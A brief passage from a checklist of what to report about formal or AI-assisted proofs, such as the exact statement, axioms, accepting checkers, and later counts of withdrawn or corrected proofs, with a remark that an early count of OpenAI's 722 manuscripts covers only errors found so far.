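- for a formal proof, the exact statement, the axioms it uses, the checkers that accepted it, and who compared the statement with the original question.
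- how many accepted proofs the team later withdrew or corrected, and the date of that count. An early count, like the one for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, includes only the errors found so far.
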